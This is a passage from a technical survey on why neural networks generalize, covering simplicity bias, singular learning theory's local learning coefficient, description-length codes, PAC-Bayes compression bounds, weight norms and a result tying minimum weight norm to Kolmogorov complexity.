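Images are very different from seven-bit functions, but Mingard and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained fully connected networks on 1,000 images of handwritten digits and on 5,000 images from CIFAR-10. Larger starting weights and more layers both led to more errors on new images. They estimated complexity with the critical sample ratio, which reflects how densely the boundaries between classes are packed around the images. The networks were too big for them to repeat the full calculation, so this evidence is only qualitative. They claim only to explain why networks generalize at all, and suspect that much of the recent progress in large models comes from biases of the training algorithm.

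It is harder to show that the bias is specifically toward low Kolmogorov complexity. Valle Pérez and colleagues obtained similar results with several other measures, including the size of the smallest Boolean expression for the function and two measures of how much the output changes with the input, and they treat this agreement as a sign of robustness. But constant functions score as simple and random ones as complex on any sensible measure, so measures can agree on most functions even if they measure different properties.

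Parity is a good test because it is simple by some measures and complex by others. A short program can compute it, and a circuit needs only six XOR gates. But it needs 64 terms of seven inputs each when written as an OR of AND terms, the form of Boolean expression that Valle Pérez and colleagues used. Flipping any input bit changes its output, so no function is less robust. If parity is rare among random networks, the prior follows robustness more closely than program length, at least for this function.

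In the training experiments, moving a network into the chaotic regime makes its output more sensitive to small changes in the input, so the results support a bias towards insensitive functions at least as well as a bias towards functions with short descriptions.

Joar Skalse, who worked on the 2019 perceptron paper, acknowledges in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* that these experiments do not identify the complexity measure. He expects fully connected networks to favour functions with small Boolean circuits, which would make parity simple. One could test his guess by comparing how often parity appears with how often less sensitive functions that need equally small circuits do.

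### Random sampling and gradient descent

Networks are trained by gradient descent, not by drawing random weights until one setting fits the data. The volume argument therefore also assumes that gradient descent finds each fitting function about as often as random sampling would. Mingard and colleagues report that the two methods agree to a first approximation, both on the seven-bit problem and in an earlier study of many datasets and architectures.

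Some evidence suggests that the match is imperfect. Valle Pérez and colleagues used the prior to calculate guaranteed upper limits on a network's error, which were fairly close to the true error. But the variance of the weights after training was about a tenth of what they had assumed, and when they used the measured variance, the limits rose above 50%. They suggest that gradient descent may favour good solutions more strongly than their random sampling does.

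In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) think the strict version of the assumption is probably false for real networks. Near a minimum of the loss, gradient descent converges exponentially faster along steep directions than along shallow ones, so the final weights are not distributed as they would be under random sampling. They defend a weaker version, in which the chance of ending up in a low-loss region is proportional to the region's volume under the starting distribution, however the final weights are distributed within it. That version is enough to explain generalization if the networks within each region behave alike.

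### The local learning coefficient

For networks with real-valued outputs, the weights that reproduce a function exactly usually have zero volume, so we have to measure the volume of weights that reproduce it within some tolerance. Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many parameter settings give the same function, studies how fast this volume shrinks as the tolerance shrinks. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) applies this idea to the weights near those of one trained network.

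Let w* be a setting of the weights at which the loss L has a local minimum, and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby settings whose loss is at most L(w*) + ε. For small ε,

V(ε) ≈ c ε<sup>λ</sup> (-log ε)<sup>m-1</sup>,

where c is a constant. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient, and m, the multiplicity, is a whole number that matters less.

Two examples with two weights show what λ measures. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) uses the loss w<sub>1</sub><sup>2</sup> + w<sub>2</sub><sup>2</sup>. The settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum form a disc of area πε, so λ = 1. If the loss is only w<sub>1</sub><sup>2</sup>, the second weight has no effect, and the settings form a strip of width 2√ε, so λ = 1/2. Making ε 100 times smaller shrinks the disc's area by a factor of 100 but the strip's by only 10.

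For a bowl-shaped loss in d weights, λ = d/2. Directions in which the weights can move without changing the loss make λ smaller, so 2λ acts as an effective number of weights. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) notes that a smooth, reversible change of coordinates leaves λ unchanged. Rescaling a ReLU neuron is one such change.

Halving the tolerance shrinks the volume by a factor of about 2<sup>λ</sup>, so specifying the model takes about λ more bits. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, turn this into a description length. A sender transmits n data points by first sending a model, then the data encoded with that model. The sender chooses the model from a finite grid and gives it a codeword whose length in bits is -log<sub>2</sub> of its share of weight space, so a model that works over a large volume has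 a short codeword. A finer grid fits the data better but makes the codewords longer, and the best grid has a tolerance proportional to 1/n. At that tolerance, describing the model takes λ log<sub>2</sub> n bits, apart from smaller terms.

Classical theory gives (d/2) log<sub>2</sub> n instead, which can be much larger. For a model with 1,000 weights, λ = 100 and a million data points, the classical penalty is about 10,000 bits, rather than about 2,000. Rao's *Evidence Slopes and Effective Dimension in Singular Linear Models* confirms the smaller penalty in linear models simple enough to solve exactly. The proof by Urdshals and colleagues assumes that some setting of the weights reproduces the true distribution exactly and that n grows without limit, neither of which is true of real networks.

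### Skalse's criticism

Skalse argues that singular learning theory does not explain why networks generalize. The theory shows that a Bayesian learner with enough data ends up at weights with a low λ, but it does not guarantee that these weights compute simple functions. A learner could just as well assign a low λ to complicated functions.

His example is a learner with 15 weights that fits polynomials up to x<sup>4</sup>. The constant term is a single weight, the coefficient of x is a product of two weights, and each higher coefficient has one more weight in its product, up to five for x<sup>4</sup>. He claims that this learner favours complicated solutions such as x<sup>4</sup> over simpler ones. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who works on singular learning theory, was not sure about this, and a direct calculation suggests that the claim is wrong. Fixing a coefficient at any value removes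 one weight's worth of freedom, so once the data determine all five coefficients, λ is 5/2 for every polynomial.

A more complicated function can still fill more of weight space than a simpler one. For example, a learner with one weight θ and the function (1 - θ<sup>3</sup>)x<sup>4</sup> computes x<sup>4</sup> at θ = 0 and the zero function at θ = 1. If we allow an error of 0.001 in the coefficient of x<sup>4</sup>, θ can be anywhere within 0.1 of 0 in the first case, but only within about 0.0003 of 1 in the second. With squared error as the loss, λ is 1/6 for x<sup>4</sup> and 1/2 for the zero function, so the more complicated function has the lower λ.

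In the discussion of *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Murfet accepts that λ and K can disagree. K measures how much information it takes to specify a program from scratch, while λ measures how much it takes to make an almost correct setting of the weights more precise. He thinks the theory comes close to explaining how a model with too many weights can generalize at all, but is far from explaining why neural networks do so on natural data. Skalse replies that this is exactly his criticism. Murfet also agrees that some writing about the theory has led readers to expect more from it.

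Patrick Forré, posting there as Foré, replied that Skalse is wrong to say the theory ignores the parameter-function map, because λ is calculated from that map. The theory also predicts that a Bayesian learner's average error on new data, measured by the logarithmic loss, falls like λ/n. This is correct, but the prediction takes λ as an input, and the theory doesn't explain why natural data should give networks a low λ.

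Another participant suggests a partial explanation. Suppose a network with three hidden neurons generates the data and a network with four learns it. The spare neuron can have the same incoming weights as another neuron and split that neuron's outgoing weight with it in any proportion, or it can have an outgoing weight of zero and any incoming weights. This freedom lowers λ, and it disappears if the data require all four neurons, so data from a smaller network give a lower λ. Skalse objects that this assumes the world resembles a small network, which is part of what needs explaining. The argument still links λ to a recognizable kind of simplicity, and both sides expect λ and simplicity to be correlated in real networks.

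Relying on unlimited data is a separate problem. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* warns that with finite data and very many weights, the theory's approximation errors can be very large, possibly exponential in the number of weights.

### Tests against compression

No theorem guarantees that a network with a low λ is simple, so researchers have compared λ with other measures. Urdshals and colleagues estimated λ for Pythia, a family of open language models, at many points during training and for models of up to 6.9 billion weights. To measure compressibility, they rounded the weights to a limited number of evenly spaced values and found the smallest number that kept the increase in loss to 0.5 or less. Models with a higher λ needed more values, and the relationship was nearly linear over a large part of training (R<sup>2</sup> = 0.98).

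This supports reading λ as a description length, with some reservations. λ and the required number of values both rise during training, so some correlation is likely even if neither depends on the other. The theory predicts that λ is linear in the number of bits per weight, which is the logarithm of the number of values, but the reported fit is for the number of values itself. Nobody knows the true λ of a large transformer, and the estimates depend on the sampling method's settings. The comparison is also about how compressible the weights are, so it doesn't show that the learned function has a short program.

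Scherlis and Belrose estimate the volume of weight space around a trained network where predictions stay nearly the same, rather than the rate at which that volume shrinks. They move from the trained weights in random directions until the predictions change by more than a set amount, then combine the distances. For the Pythia model with 31 million weights, they estimate that the chance of randomly drawing a network this similar is 1 in 10<sup>360,000,000</sup>. This gives a description length of 1.2 billion bits, more than the 1 billion bits needed to store the weights at 32 bits each. The method tends to underestimate volumes and so overestimate description lengths, which makes its results more useful for comparing networks than as absolute values.

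In one such comparison, Scherlis and Belrose trained two image networks on CIFAR-10 and rewarded one of them for doing badly on a separate set of images. Both fitted the training data, but the one rewarded for doing badly generalized worse and ended up with a smaller volume, as the volume account predicts. For much of training, however, it had the larger volume. As the tolerance was reduced, the volumes shrank at the rate expected of an ordinary bowl, with an exponent of half the number of weights, while published estimates of λ are lower. Scherlis and Belrose attribute the difference either to measuring changes in predictions instead of changes in loss or to weighting weight space by the starting distribution. In either case, two measures of local volume can give different estimates of how much freedom the same network has.

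## Can description length take the place of Kolmogorov complexity?

Description length is the number of bits an object takes in one chosen code, whereas Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Description length can be calculated, but it depends on the code. The minimum description length (MDL) rule, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, is to choose the model that minimizes the total number of bits needed to encode the model and then the data given the model. For a neural network, the bits for the data are easy to calculate, but the bits for the model are not, and the codes that researchers have proposed for the model give very different values.

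### Two-part codes

Suppose a sender and a receiver both have a set of inputs, such as photographs, but only the sender has the labels. In a two-part code, the sender first transmits a model and then uses its predictions to encode the labels. If the model gives a label probability p, encoding that label takes -log<sub>2</sub> p bits. The total over all the labels is the cross-entropy loss, which classifiers usually minimize in training.

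Suppose the labels are yes or no. Model A takes 50 bits to describe and then 0.5 bits per label, while model B takes 300 bits and then 0.1 bits per label. These rates correspond to typical probabilities of 71% and 93% for the correct answer. The totals in bits are:

| Labels | No model | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 310 |
| 625 | 625 | 362.5 | 362.5 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 550 | 400 |

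Model B takes 250 more bits to describe than model A but saves 0.4 bits per label, so its total description is shorter once there are more than 250/0.4 = 625 labels. With fewer labels, the rule selects A even though B predicts better. Memorizing random labels doesn't shorten the total description, because a model that contains the list of labels is as long as the list.

The result depends on the code that gave us 50 and 300 bits. Another code might describe B in 60 bits, and then we would choose B after only 25 labels. Shaw and colleagues point out that one can choose any prior over a given architecture's weights, and that this choice determines the procedure's inductive bias.

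### Encoding the weights

The most direct code writes out every weight. For the image network that Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained, this code uses 53 million bits to transmit labels that take only 166,000 bits on their own. Engineers can reduce the number of bits by deleting unimportant weights and rounding (or "quantizing") the rest.

A more effective method is to train the network in a random subspace. The weights are θ = θ<sub>0</sub> + Pw, where θ<sub>0</sub> is a random starting point, P is a fixed random matrix and w is a short list of numbers. Training adjusts only w. The receiver can generate θ<sub>0</sub> and P from a seed, so the sender transmits only the seed and w.

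In 1993, Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp proposed what is now called a variational code, which saves bits when the weights don't need to be exact. The sender and receiver agree on a prior distribution α over the weights. Training produces a second distribution, β, concentrated on weights that fit the data well. The sender draws one setting at random from β and transmits it using the code for α. Once the receiver has the weights and the labels, they can work out β and recover the random bits used for the draw. According to this "bits-back" argument, those bits don't count towards the model's description length because they can carry a separate message.

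For example, suppose a weight has 1,024 possible values, all equally likely under α, and 64 of them work equally well. Naming one value takes 10 bits, but the choice among 64 can carry 6 bits of another message, so the net length is 4 bits. This equals -log<sub>2</sub>(64/1,024), so in this case the variational code gives the same answer as measuring volume in weight space. In general, the net length is the average of log<sub>2</sub>(β(θ)/α(θ)) over draws from β, which is called the KL divergence from α to β.

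*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) notes that variational inference, a family of approximations from Bayesian statistics, can in principle estimate this code length with any of its methods. In practice, researchers usually give each weight an independent bell curve, which may poorly describe the weights that work well.

### Prequential codes

A prequential code transmits the labels without transmitting any weights. The idea comes from the statistician Philip Dawid, who published it in 1984. Applied to a neural network, it works as follows:

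1. The sender and receiver agree on an architecture, a training procedure and a random seed.
2. The sender transmits the first few labels without a model.
3. Both train identical networks on the labels sent so far.
4. The sender uses the network's predictions to encode the next block of labels. The receiver decodes them, and both return to step 3 until no labels are left.

The receiver ends up with both the labels and the trained network. Each label is encoded before the network has trained on it, so a network that only memorizes saves no bits. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) describes the total number of bits as the information content of a dataset relative to a learning algorithm.

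Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, compared these codes on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images. The table gives the lengths in thousands of bits. Entries marked "more than" leave out the cost of the labels given the model:

| Code | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Labels without a model | 199 | 166 |
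| All weights at 32 bits | more than 8,600 | more than 428,000 |
| Compressed weights | more than 400 | more than 14,000 |
| Random subspace | more than 9.3 | more than 92.8 |
| Variational | 22.2 | 89.0 |
| Prequential | 4.1 | 45.3 |

The prequential code shows that accurate networks do compress their data, although the first weight-based codes alone might suggest that they don't. With this code, the best network on CIFAR-10 reduced the labels to 27% of their original length and classified 93.3% of the test images correctly. The variational code did worse, even though its training objective is the description length itself. Its best CIFAR-10 model was a small network with a test accuracy below 70%. Blier and Ollivier leave the reason open, but it may be that independent bell curves fit the good weights badly.

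The prequential code also avoids the problem that pseudorandom labels cause for Kolmogorov complexity. No practical learner can predict the next pseudorandom label, so the code uses about 166,000 bits for these labels, compared with 45,300 for the true ones.

One weakness is that large networks predict badly when they have seen few labels, and these early losses stay in the total description length. On CIFAR-10, the best network needed fewer bits per label than using no model after 1,000 labels, but its running total didn't fall below the no-model total until 5,000 labels. Blier and Ollivier reduced the problem by switching between models as more labels arrived.

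### How many of the bits belong to the model?

A prequential code gives one total length for the labels and the network together. To estimate the network's share, researchers usually subtract the code length of the same labels under the final network. The difference, called the regret, is the area between the loss curve and the final loss. By this measure, a network is simple if it needs few examples to learn its function.

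Wilson and his co-authors give two reasons why this subtraction is not rigorous. First, both quantities are only upper bounds. Suppose the prequential code takes 1,000 bits and the labels take 900 bits given the final network, which leaves 100 bits for the network. If a better code could send the labels in 500 bits given the network, but no code could shorten the total, the network's share would be 500 bits. Second, the subtraction relies on the symmetry of information, which fails when programs have a time limit.

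Yang and colleagues prove that under certain conditions the expected regret is at least the expected description length of the trained weights. The final network must fit its training labels well, and many different sets of labels must lead to the same weights. Nobody can check this directly for a realistic network. The theorem also uses a code that gives short descriptions to weights the training procedure often produces when the labels vary. This is circular in the same way as defining a function's complexity by the network's own prior.

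Across 540 image networks trained on CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.92 between the regret and the generalization gap. An estimate of the information that the weights contain about the training set had a correlation with the gap of only 0.25 when they measured the gap in loss, and 0.08 when they measured it in classification errors. However, much of the regret's high correlation follows from how it is defined. Each block of labels is new to the network when the sender encodes it, so the regret adds up losses on new data and subtracts the loss on the training data. This is close to the generalization gap averaged over smaller training sets.

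They also derive an upper limit on the test error, but for deterministic training it never excludes a test error of 100%, however small the regret is. This is because the limit allows for the bits needed to specify which examples were in the training set, and with that many bits one can also specify a predictor that is right on exactly those examples and wrong on all others.

### Shortcuts and coloured digits

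Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, tested whether networks switch between solutions as models A and B do in the two-part example. Their networks classified handwritten digits as below 5 or at least 5. Each digit had a colour, and some images also had a watermark, a pattern of 32 pixels along the right edge. The images came from two "environments". In one, green meant a low digit and red a high one, and in the other the colours were reversed.

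In the first scenario, the shape always gave the correct label, while the colour gave it in 75% of the images. A model that uses only the colour therefore needs 0.81 bits per label, and one that identifies the shape perfectly needs none. But the shape is harder to learn, so the theory predicts that networks will rely on the colour when they have few images and on the shape when they have more.

The second scenario reverses the role of data. The researchers flipped 15% of the labels, so even a model that reads shapes perfectly needs 0.61 bits to encode each label. The two environments were equally common, so colour alone did not help predict the label. The watermark identified the environment, and the watermark and colour together determined the label exactly, but using the watermark required memorizing 100 patterns. The theory predicts that more data will make networks switch from the shape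 to the watermark, and they would then fail on images from a new environment.

Marty and colleagues made datasets in which only one kind of feature still predicted the label, by shuffling the others. They trained networks from scratch on increasing numbers of these images and used the area between the loss curve and the final loss as the model's description length. They estimated the description length per label from the model's predictions on held-out images from the original task. They also included models trained on fewer images, which had learned only part of a feature. For a given number of images, they predicted that a network would learn the model with the smallest total description length, counting both the model and the labels.

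They then trained ordinary networks on the full task and measured how much accuracy fell when they shuffled each feature. Across all the settings they tried, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. Networks stopped using the colour sooner when it was less reliable, and took longer to start using the watermark when there were more patterns to memorize.

This is good evidence for the trade-off, because the predictions came from networks that could use only one kind of feature, while the observations came from networks that could choose. It is weaker evidence that networks prefer features that are simple by some measure independent of the network. The model cost measures how many images this kind of network needs to learn a feature, so the result is that networks first rely on features they can learn from few images. Marty and colleagues acknowledge that the model cost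 depends on the learner. They tested only small fully connected networks and features that are easy to separate, and the trained networks shifted gradually where the theory predicts a jump.

### Nearly optimal codes for transformers

Shaw and colleagues tried to make the choice of prior less arbitrary. They call a two-part code universal if, for every dataset, its shortest total is at most a constant longer than that of any other two-part code. The shortest total for labels Y given inputs X is then, up to a constant, the minimum over all computable models f of

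K(f) - log<sub>2</sub> p(Y | X, f).

Such a code must be able to express every computable model f and describe it in about K(f) bits. No transformer of fixed size can do this, so Shaw and colleagues consider families of transformers that grow. They prove that there is a family whose shortest total is within a constant of the best that programs can achieve with the same limits on time and memory. The proof constructs one:

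1. Choose a universal machine and limits on its running time and memory.
2. Use a compiler to find weights that make a transformer simulate this machine, with a number of layers proportional to the running time.
3. Store the machine's program in extra tokens at the start of the input. The numbers that represent these tokens count as weights.
4. Choose a prior that gives the weights for a program of L bits a probability of 2<sup>-L</sup>.

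Every function with a short program then has a setting of the weights with a short description. But this prior gives zero probability to any weights that do not encode a program, which makes it useless for gradient descent.

A second theorem shows that a smoother prior can give the same kind of guarantee. It uses a variational code in which the prior for each group of weights is a mixture of bell curves, whose positions and widths also adapt during training. The code is short when the weights cluster tightly around a few values. Weights that store unused program space can keep their prior distribution and add nothing to the code length. All layers share the same weights, so a longer running time does not lengthen the description. Without this sharing and some form of rounding, the guaranteed length grows with the total number of weights.

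This objective is differentiable and was used in the parity experiment. It strongly favoured the 870-bit hand-built transformer there, but training from random weights did not find a comparable solution. The theorems describe only the minimum of the objective, so they are of little use for networks whose training stops far from it. They also do not remove the additive constant.

### Compression bounds as an explanation

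The earlier limit on the error of a learner that picks the shortest rule applies only to rules that fit all the training data. A similar limit allows for training errors. Suppose a network takes L bits in a prefix code that was fixed before anyone saw the data. With probability at least 1 - δ, its error rate on new data is at most

training error + √((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n),

where n is the number of training examples. This simple version belongs to a family called PAC-Bayes bounds. At 53 million bits and 50,000 images, the square root is about 19, or 1,900 percentage points, which says nothing. To guarantee a gap of at most 10 points with δ = 0.05, the network would have to fit into about 1,440 bits.

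The theorem holds for any code, including one that gives complicated functions short codewords. Only a few functions can have short codewords, so a network with a short codeword is unlikely to fit the data by chance. The theorem partly answers the complaint of Sterkenburg and colleagues that no theorem links the simplicity of a single function to generalization. But it gives no reason to call the functions with short codewords simple.

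*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) gave the first informative guarantees of this type for networks of practical size, though the paper describes them as "far from tight". ImageNet is a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2022) obtained much shorter codes by training in random subspaces and rounding the remaining numbers to a few learned values. Its best MNIST network took 0.38 kilobytes (about 3,000 bits), compared with 6.23 kilobytes in the earlier work.

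With a sharper version of the formula, they guaranteed error rates of at most 11.6% on MNIST, 58.2% on CIFAR-10 and 93.5% on ImageNet. Random guessing would give 90%, 90% and 99.9%. These limits are far above the error rates of good networks, but Lotfi and colleagues also used them to study what makes a network generalize:

- A convolutional network, which applies the same weights across the whole image, was more compressible on CIFAR-10 than a fully connected network with equally many weights. Shuffling the pixels removed this advantage.
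- With shuffled labels, neither network was compressible enough for the bound to say anything.
- On CIFAR-10, the bound was 74.7% for a network trained on small batches of images and 75.3% for one trained on all images at once, so the randomness of small batches does not seem essential.

They conclude that compression alone can explain many properties of generalization. They rightly exclude bounds that use part of the training data to choose the code. Such a bound can guarantee an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10, but most of the learning happens before the code is fixed, so computing the bound is little more than testing a trained network on held-out data.

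They also acknowledge that their bounds favour smaller models, although larger ones usually generalize better. Another limitation is that each bound applies to the compressed network, not the one people would normally use.

### What makes the bounds tight?

Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, object that a tight bound need not give the right explanation. They split the bounds of Lotfi and colleagues into the training error and a description-length term. The compressed networks had a large training error, which rose with the number of examples until it was close to their test error, whereas ordinary networks can fit their training data almost perfectly. Zhang and Louis therefore argue that the bound mainly reflects how well the compression scheme works. They also found that the description length hardly changed with the number of examples on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, and conclude that it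 does not reflect what a network gains from more data.

The point about training error is convincing, because an explanation of why an ordinary network generalizes should apply to a network that fits its data, and a bound for a compressed network with many training errors does not. The finding that description length stays flat is less conclusive. Zhang and Louis report it for subspaces of a given size, such as 10,000 dimensions, where the number of values to transmit is fixed and the length can't vary much. Lotfi and colleagues instead searched for the best size for each dataset, so the length could adapt to the task. Their best networks took 0.38 kilobytes for MNIST and 46.3 kilobytes for ImageNet, although the architectures also differed.

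Later work by Qiu and colleagues, two of whom worked on the 2022 bounds, is relevant to both points, though it doesn't mention the objection. Their method, requential coding, uses two networks, a student and a teacher. The student generates a list of possible training samples from its own predictions, using a random generator that the receiver can reproduce. The sender uses the teacher, which trains on real data, to select one of these samples and transmits only its position in the list. The number of bits needed for each selection is roughly the KL divergence between the teacher's and the student's distributions, which is close to zero when they agree. The receiver can rebuild the student from the selections without the teacher.

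The length of this code depends on how much the student has to learn, not directly on the number of weights or the randomness of the data. For models with 100 million weights, the code length per token was between a tenth and a hundredth of the prequential code length. At the same loss, larger models took fewer bits than smaller ones, the opposite of the pattern in the earlier bounds. For language models trained on 20 tokens per weight, the bounds became tighter as the models grew, and they were also tighter than bounds that assume every weight can be rounded to 4 bits without losing any accuracy.

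This weakens the objection, because the student's loss stays close to the teacher's and the code length varies with the data. Random strings produced almost no code, images more, and text the most. But the guarantee covers only the student, which approximates the teacher. The code length also never falls, even if the student later forgets what it learned. Part of the advantage of larger models comes from the extra computation they use for coding. Qiu and colleagues think smaller models might compress further if larger ones helped encode their training data.

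### What the choice of code leaves open

The three test functions show how much the length of a prequential code depends on the learner. The frequency-counting predictor from the example of Putnam's argument encodes the constant function's 128 labels in 7 bits. It needs 131 bits for parity, about as many as for a random function, because it ignores the input and only counts zeros and ones.

A second learner could give half its weight to this counting rule and half to the rule for parity. Parity then takes 1 bit, the constant function 8 and a random function about 132. With a neural network as the learner, the number of bits for parity depends on how soon the network starts to predict new inputs correctly. If it never does better than chance, the description is no shorter than the 128-bit table. The hand-built transformer doesn't give a shorter description at this size either, since its weights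 take 870 bits.

The choice of learner can determine whether parity counts as simple, but no choice gives most random functions short descriptions. The learner plays the same role here as the programming language in Kolmogorov complexity. It also includes any information already in the network before training on the labels. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining, an earlier round of training on other data, shortens the descriptions of complex solutions, so the same function can be complex for a new network and simple for a pretrained one.

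Different codes give different numbers of bits, even for the same data and similar networks. Wilson and his co-authors found that prequential estimates of a model's description length are typically several times larger than requential ones, though the two often rank datasets similarly. Comparisons made with a single code are therefore more reliable than the absolute numbers. They are easiest to interpret when the networks share an architecture and a training procedure, because otherwise the learner that defines the code changes along with the function the code describes.

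## Do small weights mean a simple function?

The size of a network's weights is easy to measure, and training usually includes weight decay to keep it small. But rescaling the neurons changes the weights' size without changing the function. We can instead measure the function by the smallest weight size among all the networks that compute it. For one architecture, this minimum counts the bends in the function's graph, and for another it is closely tied to Kolmogorov complexity.

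### Four weight norms

Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning*, compare several weight norms. The most common ones are:

- The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute values of the weights.
- The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of their squares. Weight decay shrinks this one.
- The spectral norm of a layer is the largest factor by which its weight matrix can stretch a vector. For a whole network, researchers multiply the spectral norms of the layers.
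- The path norm follows every path from an input to an output, multiplies the weights along it, and adds up the absolute values of these products. Another version adds up their squares.

A small network shows how they differ. It has two inputs and two hidden ReLU neurons, and computes

ReLU(x<sub>1</sub> - x<sub>2</sub>) + ReLU(x<sub>2</sub> - x<sub>1</sub>).

This is the distance between the two inputs, which for bits is XOR. All six weights are 1 or -1. Rescaling one or both hidden neurons by 10 (incoming weights multiplied, outgoing weight divided) changes most of the norms but not the function:

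| Norm | Original | Both neurons rescaled | One neuron rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 6 | 40.2 | 23.1 |
| L2 | 2.4 | 20.0 | 14.2 |
| Product of spectral norms | 2.8 | 2.8 | 14.3 |
| Path | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Rescaling never changes the path norm, because every path through a rescaled neuron contains both the factor of 10 and the factor of 1/10. The path norm is also easy to compute. For this network, it is the output when we replace each weight with its absolute value and set both inputs to 1. *A path-norm toolkit for modern networks* (Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues, 2023) extends the path norm to most modern ReLU networks, though not to the attention layers of transformers. It also calculates the resulting bound on the generalization gap for an image network trained on ImageNet, which was about 30 orders of magnitude too large.

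Even the path norm can differ between networks that compute the same function. Suppose we add two more hidden neurons to the XOR network, each computing ReLU(x<sub>1</sub>), and give them outgoing weights of 1 and -1. Their contributions cancel, so the network computes the same function as before, but its path norm rises from 4 to 6.

A classifier's weights can also shrink without changing its predictions, because the predicted class depends only on which score is highest. If we divide all the weights of a ReLU network without biases by the same number, the scores shrink but every predicted class stays the same, so the norm can be as small as we like. Training with the cross-entropy loss, by contrast, keeps increasing the weights even after the network classifies every training example correctly, because larger scores reduce the loss further. The size of the weights then mostly reflects how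 long training lasted. Neyshabur and colleagues therefore compare norms relative to the margin, the amount by which the score of the correct class exceeds the next highest score. With this correction, networks trained on random CIFAR-10 labels had larger norms than networks trained on the true labels, for all four measures they tested. A measure of simplicity should show this difference, but *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019) reports that many norms fail a broader test in which the training settings also vary.

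### The smallest norm that computes a function

We can measure a function f by the smallest norm of any network that computes it. This minimum doesn't depend on which network computes f, so rescaling a network or adding neurons that cancel cannot change it.

In *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?*, Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019) worked out the minimum norm for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, any number of neurons and a single input x. Their norm is half the sum of the squared weights, leaving out the biases. A neuron with incoming weight w and outgoing weight v contributes (w<sup>2</sup> + v<sup>2</sup>)/2 to it. Rescaling can change this contribution but not the product wv, and the contribution is smallest, at |wv|, when the two weights are equal in absolute value. After the best rescaling, the squared penalty on the weights therefore becomes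 a sum of absolute values, with one term for each neuron.

Each neuron adds one bend to the graph of the function, and |wv| is the change of slope at that bend. For a function f whose graph consists of straight pieces, the minimum norm is the larger of two numbers:

- the sum of the absolute changes of slope at all the bends
- the absolute value of the sum of the slopes at the far left and the far right.

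For curved functions, the integral of |f''(x)| replaces the first sum. A constant function scores 0, and a single ReLU scores 1. The function |x| scores 2, because its slope changes from -1 to 1. The straight line f(x) = x has no bends but also scores 2, because a ReLU network needs two neurons to represent it, as ReLU(x) - ReLU(-x).

This minimum has little to do with program length. For a zigzag with 1,000 straight pieces whose slopes alternate between 1 and -1, with a flat line on either side, the minimum is 2,000. If the bends are evenly spaced, a very short program can describe the function. If coin tosses determine the spacing, no short program can, but the minimum is still 2,000. The norm depends on the number and sharpness of the bends, not on any pattern in their positions.

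Different functions can also fit the same data with the same minimum norm. Joining neighbouring data points with straight lines always achieves this minimum if we choose the slopes at the two ends well, but a curve that changes its slope gradually can have the same total change of slope. Savarese and colleagues trained one network with 20 hidden neurons and another with 100 on the same ten points. Both reached the minimum cost of 4.35, but they learned visibly different functions. *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets* (2019) extends the definition to functions of several inputs and studies which have a finite cost.

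### Musat's theorem

The minimum norm is much closer to Kolmogorov complexity if the network can run programs. In *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, Musat (2026) studies looped transformers, which apply the same layers repeatedly until the network outputs a stop signal. Their working memory grows by one position at each step, so they can simulate any Turing machine. The weights have constant precision, meaning each is a multiple of a fixed number δ and cannot exceed a fixed maximum.

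Let N(f) be the smallest possible sum of |w/δ|<sup>p</sup> over all the weights w of a looped transformer that computes f. With p = 1 this is the L1 norm in units of δ, and with p = 2 it is the square of the L2 norm in those units. The theorem states that

N(f) ~ K(f) / log<sub>2</sub> K(f),

where the sign ~ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) grows.

Constant precision is essential. If weights could be arbitrarily small, a network could spread its information over many tiny weights at almost no cost. Here a weight is either zero or at least δ in size, so each nonzero weight adds at least 1 to the sum. A network with a small norm therefore has few nonzero weights, and it has a short description because one can simply list them:

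1. Suppose the network has S nonzero weights. Remove every neuron that has no nonzero incoming weight, since it does nothing. About S neurons are left at most, so no weight matrix needs more than about S rows and S columns.
2. For each row, record how many nonzero weights it contains. This takes a number of bits proportional to S in total.
3. For each nonzero weight, record its column, which takes about log<sub>2</sub> S bits.
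4. Record the values. They take a number of bits proportional to the norm.
5. Add a fixed program that runs any looped transformer from such a list.

Step 3 uses most of the bits. The description takes N log<sub>2</sub> N bits plus a multiple of N, where N is the network's norm in units of δ. K(f) cannot exceed this length, so N must be at least about K(f)/log<sub>2</sub> K(f).

The other half of the proof starts from the shortest program for f and builds a network with a small norm. Storing the program as a list of weight values would be wasteful, because each value holds only a fixed number of bits. Musat instead stores it in the pattern of zeros. For example, a 4 × 4 matrix with exactly three nonzero entries can have 560 different patterns, which is enough to store 9 bits. Each nonzero weight then accounts for 3 bits, even though all three have the same value. In a larger and sparser matrix,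 each position carries more information. The full construction works as follows:

1. Write the program of n bits as the pattern of a large square matrix in which every entry is 0 or δ.
2. Add a small circuit with one pointer for the row and one for the column. At each pass through the loop, it reads one entry of the matrix and moves on to the next.
3. Copy the entries into the working memory as they come out.
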